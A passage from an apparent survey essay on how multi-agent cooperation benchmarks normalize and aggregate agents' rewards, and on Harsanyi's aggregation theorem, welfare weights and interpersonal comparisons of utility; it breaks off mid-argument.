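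This removes any multiplier or constant that applies to all the agents in a scenario, but it doesn't remove a difference in scale between them, because the averaging comes first. Suppose a scenario has two focal agents. The random pair gets (0, 0) and the best pair gets (10, 10), so a pair with returns of (8, 2) scores 0.5 and a pair with (2, 6) scores 0.4. If the second seat's rewards are ten times as large, the best pair gets (10, 100), and the same two pairs score 0.25 and 0.56.

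The formula puts scenarios on a common scale so that a researcher can average over them. It weights each scenario by one divided by the distance between its reference scores, so the average depends on how well the reference agents play. Suppose that in each of two scenarios the worst agent, which plays at random, gets 0 and the best gets 10. Population A gets 4 in the first and 6 in the second, for an average score of 0.5, while population B gets 6 and 5, for an average of 0.55. If the random agent had instead got −40 in the first scenario, A would average 0.74 and B 0.71, putting A ahead even though neither population's payoffs had changed.

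Something similar happened in Coins, a game in which agents lose reward when others pick up coins of their colour. Returns are normally around zero if everyone defects and strongly positive if everyone cooperates, but the random agent got a large negative return, so every trained population looked good by comparison. When Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

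The upper limit was unreliable too. Agapiou and colleagues list eleven scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than the random agent, and five more in which they had to train a replacement. They warn that scores look artificially high in such cases. In one group of cooking scenarios, the random agent beat all the others because it stayed out of the way of competent bots. Leibo and colleagues found that exploiters also did poorly in Clean Up and an open version of the commons game, where a selfish agent ruins the resource it depends on. They suggest training exploiters that share rewards within the group. That would probably give a better upper limit, but that limit would itself depend on summing the agents' rewards.

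These weights affect one of the benchmark's findings. In both versions, agents trained on the average return of the whole group had a lower overall score, averaged over normalized scores, than agents trained on their own returns, although in Clean Up only the agents trained on group return did clearly better than random. The Clean Up result is the safer of the two because it doesn't depend on how much weight Clean Up gets. Leibo and colleagues also mention causes unrelated to scoring, such as the difficulty an agent has in learning from a group reward which of its own actions helped.

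### Agents trained on different welfare functions

A single score is harder to choose when a game has several cooperative outcomes. Stastny and colleagues wanted to compare games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where everyone agrees on what cooperation is, with bargaining problems, where the agents prefer different efficient outcomes. They tested pairs of agents that had trained together (self-play) and pairs that had trained separately (cross-play), as agents from different developers would have.

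Some of their agents used a form of tit-for-tat. These agents learned a policy that maximised a chosen welfare function and switched to punishment if they detected their partner departing from that policy. The welfare function was either the sum of the two agents' returns or that sum minus a penalty for the gap between their recent rewards.

Scoring all the pairs by the sum would have favoured the agents that had trained on it. Stastny and colleagues therefore took the best result over the set *W* of welfare functions used in that game:

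$$\text{score}(\pi)=\max_{w\in W}\ \frac{w(\pi)-w(\pi^d)}{\max_{\pi'}w(\pi')-w(\pi^d)}$$

Here $\pi^d$ is a joint policy that represents failed cooperation. A pair scores 1 if its joint policy is optimal under either function. In the game with matching payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), always matching on the second outcome achieves only 4/5 of the highest sum, but it scores 1 if the inequality penalty is large enough to make it optimal under the other function.

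In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a symmetric coin-collecting game, agents usually cooperated in cross-play as well as in self-play. In the bargaining problems, scores fell slightly in cross-play when both agents had trained on the same welfare function and much further when they had trained on different ones. The clearest numbers come from a bargaining version of the coin game, which has shared coins that both players must step on together and private coins that one player can take alone. Each shared coin benefits one player more than the other. The summed payoff is highest if the players take only shared coins, while the inequality-averse function gives a higher score if the player who gains less sometimes takes a private coin.

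Tit-for-tat agents in this game scored 0.82 in cross-play if both had trained on the sum and 0.95 if both had trained on the inequality-averse function. When each had trained on a different function, the score was 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which. A likely explanation is that the agents clash only if the player who gains less is the inequality-averse one. That player takes private coins, and Stastny and colleagues observed agents treating such moves as defection and punishing them. If the player who gains less has trained on the sum, it never takes a private coin, so there is nothing to punish. Letting one agent accept either welfare function raised the score of 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was.

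The researchers made the contrast between the two groups of agents somewhat clearer by discarding agents that trained on the sum but learned the more equal outcome in the simpler bargaining game. A second learning algorithm, which doesn't take a welfare function as an input, mostly produced equal outcomes in the coin game. When the researchers sorted its agents by the outcome they seemed to favour, they found little extra failure.

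Each agent knew the other's rewards exactly, so different units did not cause these failures, but the units did determine what the two sides disagreed about. In the game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), the first outcome has the higher sum, while a strong enough dislike of inequality favors the second. Doubling player 2's rewards gives (4, 2) and (2, 4), which have equal sums and equal gaps, so the two sides no longer disagree. Tripling them gives (4, 3) and (2, 6), and the two sides swap preferences. Taking the better of the two scores keeps the choice between these welfare functions from lowering a pair of agents' score, but both functions still use whatever units the game supplies.

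### Counting cooperators in the Concordia contest

Another approach, which Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, is to leave payoffs out of the score. The paper describes a 2024 contest for agents built on language models. The agents took part in simulated social situations, described entirely in text, such as haggling over fruit or deciding whether to join a strike. Another program, the game master, determined the results of their actions.

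Under the proposed protocol, the designers of a scenario divide the possible strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones. An agent's score is then the share of all agents in the scenario that play jointly cooperative strategies when that agent takes part. Smith and colleagues say that relying on prior knowledge of what counts as cooperative lets them "sidestep many well-known problems involving interpersonal comparisons of welfare".

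Once the labels are fixed, the score avoids the problem, as Altmann and colleagues' count of cooperative rounds did. It works equally well for a worker and a boss whose rewards have nothing in common. It even works if no one has specified any rewards, as in the protocol's environments.

However, the score does not measure how much anyone gains. A scenario in which cooperation saves a village counts the same as one in which it saves a few coins. More cooperation is also not always better. Agapiou and colleagues report that apples in Clean Up grow fastest when two of the seven players are cleaning. If cleaning is the cooperative strategy, two cleaners give a score of 29% and seven give 100%, even though nobody is picking apples when all seven clean.

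Designers can avoid that result by labelling whole arrangements instead of single actions, which the word "jointly" allows, but they must then decide which arrangements count as cooperative. Taking turns at the river seems an easy case. An arrangement in which the same two players clean all day while the other five eat is harder, because approving it means judging that the five players' gains justify the two players' losses. The labels avoid interpersonal comparison only where every agent gains from the behaviour labelled cooperative. In that case, they have the same limit as Sourbut and colleagues' definition, which cannot rank the efficient outcomes of a bargaining problem.

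Smith and colleagues describe this protocol as an ideal, but the contest used a different score. A language model scored each agent on what had happened to it, using criteria that varied by scenario. The organizers treated these individual returns as measures of cooperation because they had designed the scenarios so that agents would usually need to cooperate to do well for themselves. They then rescaled the returns so that the lowest score theoretically possible in a scenario became 0 and the highest became 1. On this scale, the average agent scored 0.43, and the highest average for a single scenario was almost 0.9.

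When scores are scaled by theoretical limits, one bad contestant cannot shift everyone else's scores, whereas a bad random agent can in Melting Pot. But the highest possible individual return may require exploiting another player. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from −3 to 0, an agent that gets −1 from mutual cooperation scores 0.67, while a successful exploiter scores 1. One of the contest's five settings included rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a score below 1 in that setting does not necessarily mean the agent failed to cooperate.

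The organizers ranked the 25 teams' agents by Elo ratings, which are built from wins and losses, because they judged that the scenarios' varying settings made the raw scores incomparable. These ratings depend on which of two agents did better, not on how much better, so they need no common unit across scenarios. Smith and colleagues also applied several voting rules to the same results, treating them like ballots that rank the agents. The eventual winner had been fourth by Elo after the first stage. It was joint second under Copeland's method, which counts how many rivals an agent beats head to head, and eighth under a rule called ranked pairs. After removing the units, the organizers still had to choose how to combine rankings, and the choice mattered for everyone below the top few places.

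## Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and the weights it leaves open

The best-known argument for adding up utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he considered a group of agents and a single social ranking of what might happen to them. The ranking might belong to a government, a moral observer or the designer of a multi-agent system.

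Harsanyi's theorem assumes that each agent's preferences among gambles, and the social ranking of the same gambles, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. The axioms require a ranking to cover every pair of gambles (completeness) and contain no cycles (transitivity). If x is better than y and y is better than z, some gamble between x and z must be better than y and another must be worse (continuity). If x is better than y, mixing each with the same chance of any third gamble must not change which is better (independence).

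A further premise, Pareto indifference, links the agents to the social ranking. If every agent is indifferent between two gambles, the social ranking must place them level. It follows that for any von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities $u_1,\dots,u_n$ of the agents and *W* of the social ranking, there are numbers $w_1,\dots,w_n$ and *b* such that

$$W(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,u_i(x)+b$$

The constant *b* doesn't affect the ranking, so only the welfare weights $w_i$ matter. Pareto indifference allows them to have any sign. It is satisfied even by *W* = −$u_1$, which always favours whatever agent 1 likes least. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) shows how stronger conditions restrict the signs.

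| Condition linking the agents to the social ranking | Weights |
|---|---|
| If every agent is indifferent between x and y, they rank level | Any sign |
| If every agent finds x at least as good as y, x ranks at least as high | None negative |
| The same, and if some agent also strictly prefers x, x ranks higher | All positive |

Harsanyi's proof used Pareto indifference, and he suggested the strongest version, strong Pareto, in a footnote. The LessWrong forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI system that must combine many people's preferences. It instead requires the system to prefer A to B whenever every person strictly prefers A to B, and assumes that at least one such pair exists. Pareto indifference follows from this condition. If everyone is indifferent between two options, adding a tiny chance of something everyone wants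 to either option makes everyone prefer that option. The system must then prefer it too, however tiny the chance, so by continuity it cannot have strictly preferred one of the original options. The condition allows some weights to be zero, so the system could follow one person and ignore the rest.

### A proof for two agents

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves the theorem for two agents using only a few comparisons between gambles. Each agent's utility is 0 for its worst outcome and 1 for its best, and (*a*, *s*) is an outcome that gives agent 1 utility *a* and agent 2 utility *s*. We assume for now that anything that can happen to agent 1 can happen together with anything that can happen to agent 2. The zero of the social utility scale *W* is arbitrary, so we set *W*(0, 0) = 0.

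Consider two coin tosses. One yields (*a*, *s*) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The other yields (*a*, 0) on heads and (0, *s*) on tails. In both, agent 1 has an even chance of *a* and of 0, and agent 2 has an even chance of *s* and of 0. Both agents are indifferent between the tosses, so by Pareto indifference the tosses have the same social utility. The social utility of a gamble is the expected social utility of its outcomes, so

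$$\tfrac12W(a,s)+\tfrac12W(0,0)=\tfrac12W(a,0)+\tfrac12W(0,s)$$

and therefore *W*(*a*, *s*) = *W*(*a*, 0) + *W*(0, *s*).

Next, compare (*a*, 0) for certain with a gamble that yields (1, 0) with probability *a* and otherwise (0, 0). Agent 1's expected utility is *a* either way, and agent 2 gets 0 either way. Pareto indifference gives *W*(*a*, 0) = *a*·*W*(1, 0). The same argument for agent 2 gives *W*(0, *s*) = *s*·*W*(0, 1). If we write $w_1$ for *W*(1, 0) and $w_2$ for *W*(0, 1), the result is

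$$W(a,s)=w_1a+w_2s$$

The weight $w_1$ is the social value of moving agent 1 from its worst outcome to its best while agent 2 stays at its worst. Strong Pareto makes it positive because it requires (1, 0) to rank above (0, 0). None of the premises fixes its size relative to $w_2$.

The assumption that outcomes recombine freely rarely holds in a game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, one player gets its best payoff only when the other gets its worst. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi relied on the assumption without stating it until 1992, but that his original theorem is true without it. A plot of the feasible pairs of utilities, including those the agents can reach by gambling, shows why. A point between two others represents a gamble on them, so social utility changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the set. Its graph is therefore flat, as the formula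 for *W* expresses.

If the feasible set has an area, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, only one ratio of weights fits a given social ranking (unless the ranking treats all outcomes as equally good), whereas many ratios can fit if the set is a line segment. For example, when two agents always receive identical rewards, the ranking *W* = $u_1$ can also be written as $\tfrac12u_1+\tfrac12u_2$ or as $2u_1-u_2$, so a weight can be negative even though the ranking never conflicts with either agent's preferences. In a zero-sum game, one agent gains only if the other loses, so strong Pareto allows the social ranking to match agent 1's preferences, match agent 2's, or treat all outcomes as equally good.

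### How the weights absorb a change of scale

Multiplying agent 2's utility by a positive number *k* doesn't disturb Harsanyi's conclusion, because dividing the weight by *k* restores the same total:

$$w_2u_2=\frac{w_2}{k}\,(k\,u_2)$$

Take the game in which matching on B gives payoffs of (4, 1) and matching on S gives (2, 2). A designer who ranks outcomes by $u_1+u_2$ puts B first, and one who ranks them by $u_1+3u_2$ puts S first. Both rankings satisfy every premise of the theorem, including strong Pareto. If somebody triples all of player 2's recorded rewards, the first designer needs the formula $u_1+\tfrac13u_2$ to keep the same ranking, and the second needs $u_1+u_2$. Equal weights now produce the second designer's ranking instead of the first's.

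Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, because units are arbitrary, we can always choose utility scales with the weights built in. Every ranking that satisfies the premises with positive weights can therefore be represented by an unweighted sum on some choice of scales. Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to prefer the sum of the rewards as a programmer wrote them over any other positively weighted sum.

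Once the scales are fixed, however, we can read from the weights how the ranking trades off one agent's gains against another's. A designer who is indifferent between B and S in this game must be giving player 2 twice player 1's weight. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed deriving interpersonal comparisons in this way from a social ranking that people already judge to be fair. His proposal is little help to a designer who needs the comparisons before constructing the ranking.

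Harsanyi drew an analogy with probability. A rational person who lacks enough evidence to assign objective probabilities must still act as if they had assigned some, and a rational and impartial person must likewise act as if they compared utilities. The analogy supports the claim that a consistent ranking commits its author to an exchange rate, but it helps less in choosing the right rate. People who start with different probabilities often converge as they observe more of the world, whereas no observation of the agents' choices favours one set of welfare weights over another.

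### What the premises rule out

Although the theorem leaves the weights open, it excludes many other rules. Suppose a designer wants to maximise the expected utility of whoever ends up worse off. A coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) always leaves somebody with 0, so the designer would rather give both agents 0.4 for certain. Both agents prefer the toss, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5. The LessWrong post makes this argument against adding any term for equality to an AI system's goals, because the system may then choose something that everybody it serves would reject.

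The designer could instead maximise the lower of the two expected utilities. The toss then ranks above both (1, 0) and (0, 1), which tie with each other. This violates independence, which requires a toss between two equally good outcomes to be exactly as good as either. Maximising the product of expected gains violates the axiom in the same way. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that such cases are a reason to reject independence for social rankings, since tossing a coin for something that two people cannot share seems fairer than simply giving it to one of them.

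A commenter on the LessWrong post gives an example in which the conflict affects whether agents will cooperate at all. One agent wants the universe turned into paperclips and the other wants staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of getting its way. An AI system that leaves neither worse off than fighting must rank an even lottery between paperclips and staples above either outcome for certain, which no weighted sum of their utilities can do. Another commenter replies that the agents could toss the coin first and then build a system that maximises the winner's utility. This gives each agent a 50% chance, but the coin toss balances their interests, and the system they build doesn't take fairness into account.

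The premises also rule out weights that change from one choice to the next. Such weights can make everyone worse off, as in the pair of Prisoner's Dilemmas with different multipliers.

Mongin thinks this negative use of the theorem is the most defensible. Someone who accepts the premises cannot also refuse all comparisons between people, or consider only the worst off, when deciding how to distribute income.

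### What anonymity adds

Mongin objects that Harsanyi's framework has no way to state anonymity, which seems to be all that is needed to get from a weighted sum to one with equal weights. The framework contains one fixed list of utility functions, and the weights depend on which functions are on the list, so any symmetry in the formula would be a coincidence. Rescaling the utilities until the weights are equal doesn't help either, because none of the axioms determines which rescalings are legitimate.

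d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, solve the formal problem by enlarging the framework. They keep the agents' preferences fixed but consider every set of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities that represents them. A social rule takes each such set and produces a ranking. Their crucial condition is that the ranking of two outcomes must depend only on the utility numbers assigned to them. If those numbers are (4, 1) and (2, 2), the verdict must be the same whichever outcomes and whichever representation produced them.

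Under this condition, the same weights apply to every representation and no longer adjust when the units change, so tripling agent 2's utilities can reverse the social ranking even though nobody's preferences have changed. Anonymity, together with independence and strong Pareto, then makes the weights equal.

Independence provides the unit comparability that a sum requires. If two outcomes are each mixed with the same third outcome, keeping probability λ on the original, the utility difference between them is multiplied by λ for every agent. Under independence, such mixing never changes the ranking, so the ranking must also stay the same when all the agents' utilities are multiplied by a common positive factor and a separate constant is added to each. It need not stay the same when only one agent's utility is rescaled, because a shared gamble scales every agent's utility differences by the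 same factor. d'Aspremont and Mongin show that, in their framework, independence and unit comparability are logically equivalent.

The equal weights mean little, however, unless the players' rewards were already in comparable units. In player 2's original units, anonymity makes (4, 1) as good as (1, 4), which implies an exchange rate of one for one. If we triple player 2's rewards before applying anonymity, (4, 3) is as good as (3, 4). In the original units, this makes (4, 1) as good as (3, 4/3), so a third of a unit gained by player 2 makes up for a whole unit lost by player 1. The two exchange rates conflict, and anonymity does not determine which units to use. We could avoid the choice by requiring the ranking to survive every separate rescaling of the players' rewards, but then only a dictatorship would remain, as Mongin proves for preferences over gambles, and a dictatorship is not anonymous.

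Gustafsson and Kowalczyk assume that we can compare how well off the agents are, and that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Given Harsanyi's premises, it follows that everyone has the same utility function of well-being, apart from an added constant, so the weights are equal on that common scale. The argument requires no prior measure of differences between levels of well-being.

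It also requires everyone to have the same attitude to risk, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call incredible. Suppose two agents are equally well off whenever they have the same number of apples. Agent 1 assigns utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1 to having none, four and ten apples, while agent 2 assigns 0, 0.4 and 1. If one agent has ten apples and the other has none, swapping their holdings leaves the weighted sum unchanged only if the weights are equal. If one has four and the other has none, the swap leaves the sum unchanged only if agent 2's weight is 1.75 times agent 1's. No weights satisfy both conditions, so a designer must give up either one of Harsanyi's premises or this form of impartiality.

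Researchers disagree about whether the theorem assumes interpersonal comparisons from the start. John Broome thinks they enter through the completeness premise, since a complete social ranking must compare outcomes in which one person gains and another loses. Mongin agrees that the premises contain such comparisons but thinks they don't come from any single premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Harsanyi that the theorem doesn't depend on them. On their reading, the theorem adds people's contributions to social utility, each already converted by a weight, rather than adding their well-being directly.

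### Whether these utilities measure well-being

Harsanyi believed he had justified utilitarianism with both this theorem and another about an impartial observer who might turn out to be anyone. Amartya Sen replied that the aggregation theorem was "primarily a representation theorem", which showed that social utility is linear in certain numbers but did not connect those numbers to people's welfare.

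Suppose well-being has a scale of its own, and each person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is the square root of their well-being, so people are cautious when gambling with it. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their total well-being is the same as if one had 10 and the other had 0. But their utilities add up to 4.47 under the equal distribution and 3.16 under the unequal one. Harsanyi's sum is therefore higher for the equal distribution, while a utilitarian who adds up well-being would be indifferent. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk identify the resulting view as prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off.

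The economist John Weymark developed the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). He argued that using von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities to represent preferences is a convention, so the linear formula has no significance of its own. In the example, each person's well-being is the square of their utility, and we could represent their preferences by well-being instead. The same social ranking would then be given by the sum of the square roots of well-being.

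Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that Sen and Weymark assume a precise quantity that may not exist. We can't say whether a box "twice as big" needs a door twice as wide until we know whether "twice as big" refers to width, surface or volume. Similarly, according to Greaves, people who wrote about well-being before the 1940s may have agreed on which lives were better without having settled how much better. Harsanyi could then legitimately make "well-being" precise by tying it to choices under risk, much as physicists had to decide what "mass" would mean after the theory of relativity.

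This defence works best if no other measure of well-being has an equal claim. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe several rivals. One rates a state by how many years in it are worth a year in good health, which assumes that well-being adds up over time. Another counts the smallest changes in pleasure that a person can notice. An advocate of either could use that measure to make the term precise, and might then find that Harsanyi's premises contradict utilitarianism. Greaves accepts that utilitarianism has no determinate truth value if the term is indeterminate, and claims only that it is true on Harsanyi's reading.

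The defence has less force when the designer already has another quantity in mind, such as a number of apples, for which "twice as many" has a clear meaning. Suppose each artificial agent in a group maximises the expected square root of the apples it collects, and a benchmark scores the group by its total number of apples. The group can take four apples each for certain, or an even chance that everyone gets ten apples or nobody gets any. The gamble has the higher expected score, at 5 apples per agent. But every agent prefers the certain four, since the square root of 4 is 2 and the gamble's expected square root is 1.58. The designer must therefore decide whether to count apples or to respect the agents' unanimous preferences.

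Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen without redefining well-being. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, measured without reference to risk. Each person prefers outcomes in which they have more well-being, but their von Neumann-Morgenstern utility may be any increasing function of it. Fleurbaey and Mongin then assume that the utilitarian's ranking extends to gambles in a way that satisfies the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference.

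For two people with well-being *x* and *y*, this means that the utilitarian's social utility is some increasing function *f* of the total. By Harsanyi's theorem, it is also a weighted sum of the two people's utilities, so

$$f(x+y)=g_1(x)+g_2(y)$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are those utilities with their weights and any constant included. If *x* rises by some amount, the right-hand side rises by an amount that doesn't depend on *y*. The left-hand side must do the same, so a given addition to the total always adds the same amount to *f*, whatever the total was before. Given continuity, *f* is a straight line, and so are $g_1$ and $g_2$. Each person's utility is therefore a linear function of their well-being, and any other social ranking that satisfies Harsanyi's premises is a weighted sum of well-being.

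The argument depends mostly on the assumption about gambles, which fails with square-root utilities. The utilitarian ranks (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) equally, so by independence a coin toss between the first two must also rank equally with (5, 5). But each person is indifferent between that toss and 2.5 units for certain, so by Pareto indifference the toss must rank equally with (2.5, 2.5), which has only half the total of (5, 5). Someone who finds Sen's example plausible can therefore reject the assumption.

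A utilitarian who thinks that well-being and von Neumann-Morgenstern utility differ in this way must, however, give up either expected utility theory or the Pareto condition for gambles. Both moves have defenders, including Diamond for the first and Fleurbaey himself for the second. Fleurbaey and Mongin therefore show that the theorem bears on utilitarianism, but not that Sen must accept its premises.

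Neither reply determines the weights. Fleurbaey and Mongin call the possibility of unequal weights a weakness from a utilitarian point of view, and Greaves concedes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted utilitarianism.

### Agents with different beliefs

Harsanyi's conclusion depends on everyone accepting the same probabilities for the gambles, and it fails if the agents disagree about them. Suppose agent 1 thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.8 and agent 2 thinks it is 0.2. The social ranking is a weighted sum of their utilities, calculated with some separate probability *q*.

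Agent 1 is indifferent between 0.8 units of utility for certain and a bet that gives them one unit if it rains. Neither option affects agent 2, so agent 2 is indifferent too. Pareto indifference then requires $q\,w_1=0.8\,w_1$, so *q* must be 0.8 unless agent 1's weight is zero. A similar bet for agent 2 requires *q* to be 0.2 unless agent 2's weight is zero. At least one agent must therefore have zero weight, which strong Pareto forbids.

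In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995), Mongin proved a general impossibility result of this kind for agents that satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms, under which an agent's preferences determine both its probabilities and its utilities. If the agents differ sufficiently in both beliefs and tastes, no social ranking can satisfy the same axioms and strong Pareto.

One response is to drop the Pareto condition where agents agree only because their beliefs differ. Greaves cites an argument by Mongin and d'Aspremont that individuals have authority over their own tastes, but their factual beliefs deserve no such deference. A commenter on the LessWrong post similarly proposes that an AI system that predicts better than the people it serves should follow what they would unanimously want if they had its probabilities. With a single set of probabilities, Harsanyi's theorem applies again.

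Andrew Critch took the opposite course in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017). He kept the requirement that a policy be Pareto-efficient by the agents' own expectations, and gave up fixed weights. If the system may randomize between policies, every efficient policy maximises a weighted sum $w_1\mathbb{E}_1[u_1]+w_2\mathbb{E}_2[u_2]$, in which each expectation uses that agent's own beliefs. Splitting each expectation according to what the system might observe shows how it must act after observing *o*. It must then maximise

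$$w_1P_1(o)\,\mathbb{E}_1[u_1\mid o]+w_2P_2(o)\,\mathbb{E}_2[u_2\mid o]$$

where $P_i(o)$ is the probability that agent *i* had given to that observation. An agent's weight therefore grows relative to the other's whenever it predicted events better. Nishant Desai, Critch and Stuart Russell developed the result for reinforcement learning in 2018 and examined how such a system behaves in a simple simulated environment.

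Suppose the two agents start with equal weights, and each day the system observes the weather and then gives one of them a prize worth 1. After a rainy day the weights are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, and the prize goes to agent 1. If both agents treat the days as independent, two rainy days make the ratio 16 to 1, while a rainy day followed by a dry one restores equality. If one agent keeps forecasting better than the other, nearly all the weight eventually moves to that agent.

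On the first day, both agents prefer this policy to a coin toss, because each expects 0.8 of a prize from it and only 0.5 from the toss. Their expectations add up to 1.6 prizes, but there is only one prize, so the realised collective return is 1 under either policy. An evaluator who measures cooperation by collective return would therefore see no benefit in the policy that both agents prefer.

The starting weights remain as arbitrary as Harsanyi's. If someone multiplies agent 2's rewards by 5 and leaves the starting weights equal, agent 2 receives the first day's prize whatever the weather, because even after rain its gain counts for 5 × 0.2 = 1, against 0.8 for agent 1. After two rainy days, agent 2's gain counts for 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, against 0.8² = 0.64 for agent 1, so agent 1 receives the prize. The choice of units doesn't change the factor by which each observation multiplies the ratio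 of the weights, but it does change how many rainy days it takes for agent 1 to win a prize.

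## Grounds for comparing one agent's gain with another's

Many economists have denied that any facts could determine which welfare weights to use. Their doubts owe much to Lionel Robbins, a British economist who argued in the 1930s that comparing two people's satisfactions is a value judgement and not part of science. William Stanley Jevons had written in 1871 that people weigh a motive only against other motives in the same mind.

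Robbins, in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938, reprinted in 1997), traced this view to a story about an Indian official who described Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism to a Brahmin. The Brahmin objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this claim, but he realised he could not refute it by observation. Multiplying all the Brahmin's utilities by ten does not change his choices.

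Robbins wanted economists to admit that treating people as equals rests on an ethical assumption. He did not want governments to stop treating people that way, and he thought that his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod about this had few practical implications. According to *Values in Economic Science*, economists began to move toward his position in 1939 with the New Welfare Economics, which tried to do without interpersonal comparisons. One of its tests was whether the winners from a policy could compensate the losers and still be better off. Greaves and Lederman (2016) object in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* that this test reintroduces such comparisons, because it effectively assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone, rich or poor.

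### What comparable units make possible

Kenneth Arrow excluded interpersonal comparisons from his theory of social choice, which uses the order of each person's preferences but not their strength. Suppose one agent ranks three options x, y, z, a second ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so majority voting produces a cycle. By Arrow's theorem, dictatorship is the only rule that always avoids such cycles under the conditions described earlier.

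In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) considered rules that rank at least three options for a finite group, whatever utilities its members have. They proved that ranking options by the unweighted sum of utilities is the only such rule that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, strong Pareto, anonymity and unit comparability. Unit comparability lets a planner compare gains between agents. It requires the ranking to stay the same if we add a separate constant to each agent's utilities or multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number.

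To see how the proof works, suppose one option gives two agents utilities of (1, 7) and another gives them (4, 3). First compare (1, 7) with (4, 4), which has the same sum. The ranking doesn't depend on where each agent's zero point is set, so we can subtract 1 from both of agent 1's utilities and 4 from both of agent 2's. This leaves (0, 3) and (3, 0), which tie by anonymity, so (1, 7) and (4, 4) tie. Strong Pareto ranks (4, 4) above (4, 3), so (1, 7) ranks above (4, 3) too. Larger groups may need several rounds of reordering and subtracting, but two lists of utilities with the same sum always reduce to zeros, so they tie.

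Treating (0, 3) and (3, 0) as a tie depends on measuring both agents' utilities in a common unit. If we could also multiply agent 1's utilities alone by ten without losing information, (0, 3) would tie with (30, 0). Then (3, 0) and (30, 0) would tie with each other, which would violate strong Pareto because agent 1 is better off in (30, 0) and agent 2 gets 0 in both.

Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, called it somewhat arbitrary to let a planner compare agents' utility gains but not their utility levels. He allowed both comparisons and still derived ranking by summed utility, by adding continuity and a requirement that agents who are indifferent between all the options have no influence on the ranking. Continuity is essential because, as Blackorby and Bossert show, leximin, which favours the worst-off agent and breaks ties by the next worst off, meets all of Maskin's other conditions.

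These theorems also limit how much weight a rule can give to distribution. d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that unit comparability itself makes the sum insensitive to inequality in utility. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that even when both gains and levels are comparable, the available rules cannot account for a range of distributional issues. Maskin mentions one such issue, raised earlier by Amartya Sen, which is that there may be a point below which misery should count for more. A rule cannot take such a point into account if its rankings must stay the same whenever everyone's utilities shift by the same amount.

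### Imagining oneself in everyone's place

The theorem assumes the common unit. Its proof comes from John Milnor's work on one person who must choose without knowing which state of the world will occur. A similar idea offers one way to find a unit. In 1953, Harsanyi imagined an observer who must choose between social outcomes without knowing which member of the group they will be. Mongin counts this argument among Harsanyi's three main arguments for utilitarianism, alongside the aggregation theorem.

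The observer gives each of the *n* identities the same probability. To imagine being agent *i* is to imagine having that agent's tastes as well as its circumstances, so the observer must rank gambles for agent *i* as agent *i* would. The observer's utility from being agent *i* in outcome *x* is therefore $a_iu_i(x)+b_i$, with $a_i$ positive, and the expected utility of *x* is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(a_i\,u_i(x)+b_i\bigr)$$

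The factor 1/*n* comes from the observer's equal chance of being each agent, but the weights $a_i$ come from the observer's own preferences about being one agent rather than another. In the game where B gives payoffs of (4, 1) and S gives (2, 2), an observer with $a_1=a_2$ chooses B and one with $a_2=3a_1$ chooses S, although both are impartial about who they will be and both respect the players' preferences.

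Philosophers call the observer's preferences extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman give the example of Makena, who prefers meat to fish, and Laurence, who prefers fish to meat. Each may also have a preference between eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. Such a preference compares utility levels across people. Preferences between gambles on these alternatives also supply a common unit, by the usual von Neumann-Morgenstern construction.

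The philosopher Matthew Adler has questioned whether a preference for being someone else makes sense, since no one could actually be another person. Greaves and Lederman think this problem is less serious than it looks. People can prefer things they could never bring about, and it is natural to say that someone would rather be Queen Victoria than Spartacus. They think it is a bigger problem that people may differ in these extended preferences.

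Harsanyi thought that people ultimately share the same extended preferences, because preferences have causes. Upbringing, education and biology explain why a person would rather live one life than another, and anyone subject to exactly the same causes would have the same preferences. So a single function could in principle describe everyone's extended preferences, with the causes as one of its inputs.

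Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, replies that a single function need not represent a single set of preferences. He describes someone whose preferences between comfort *c* and excitement *e* depend on their age *t*. We can represent these preferences in either of two ways:

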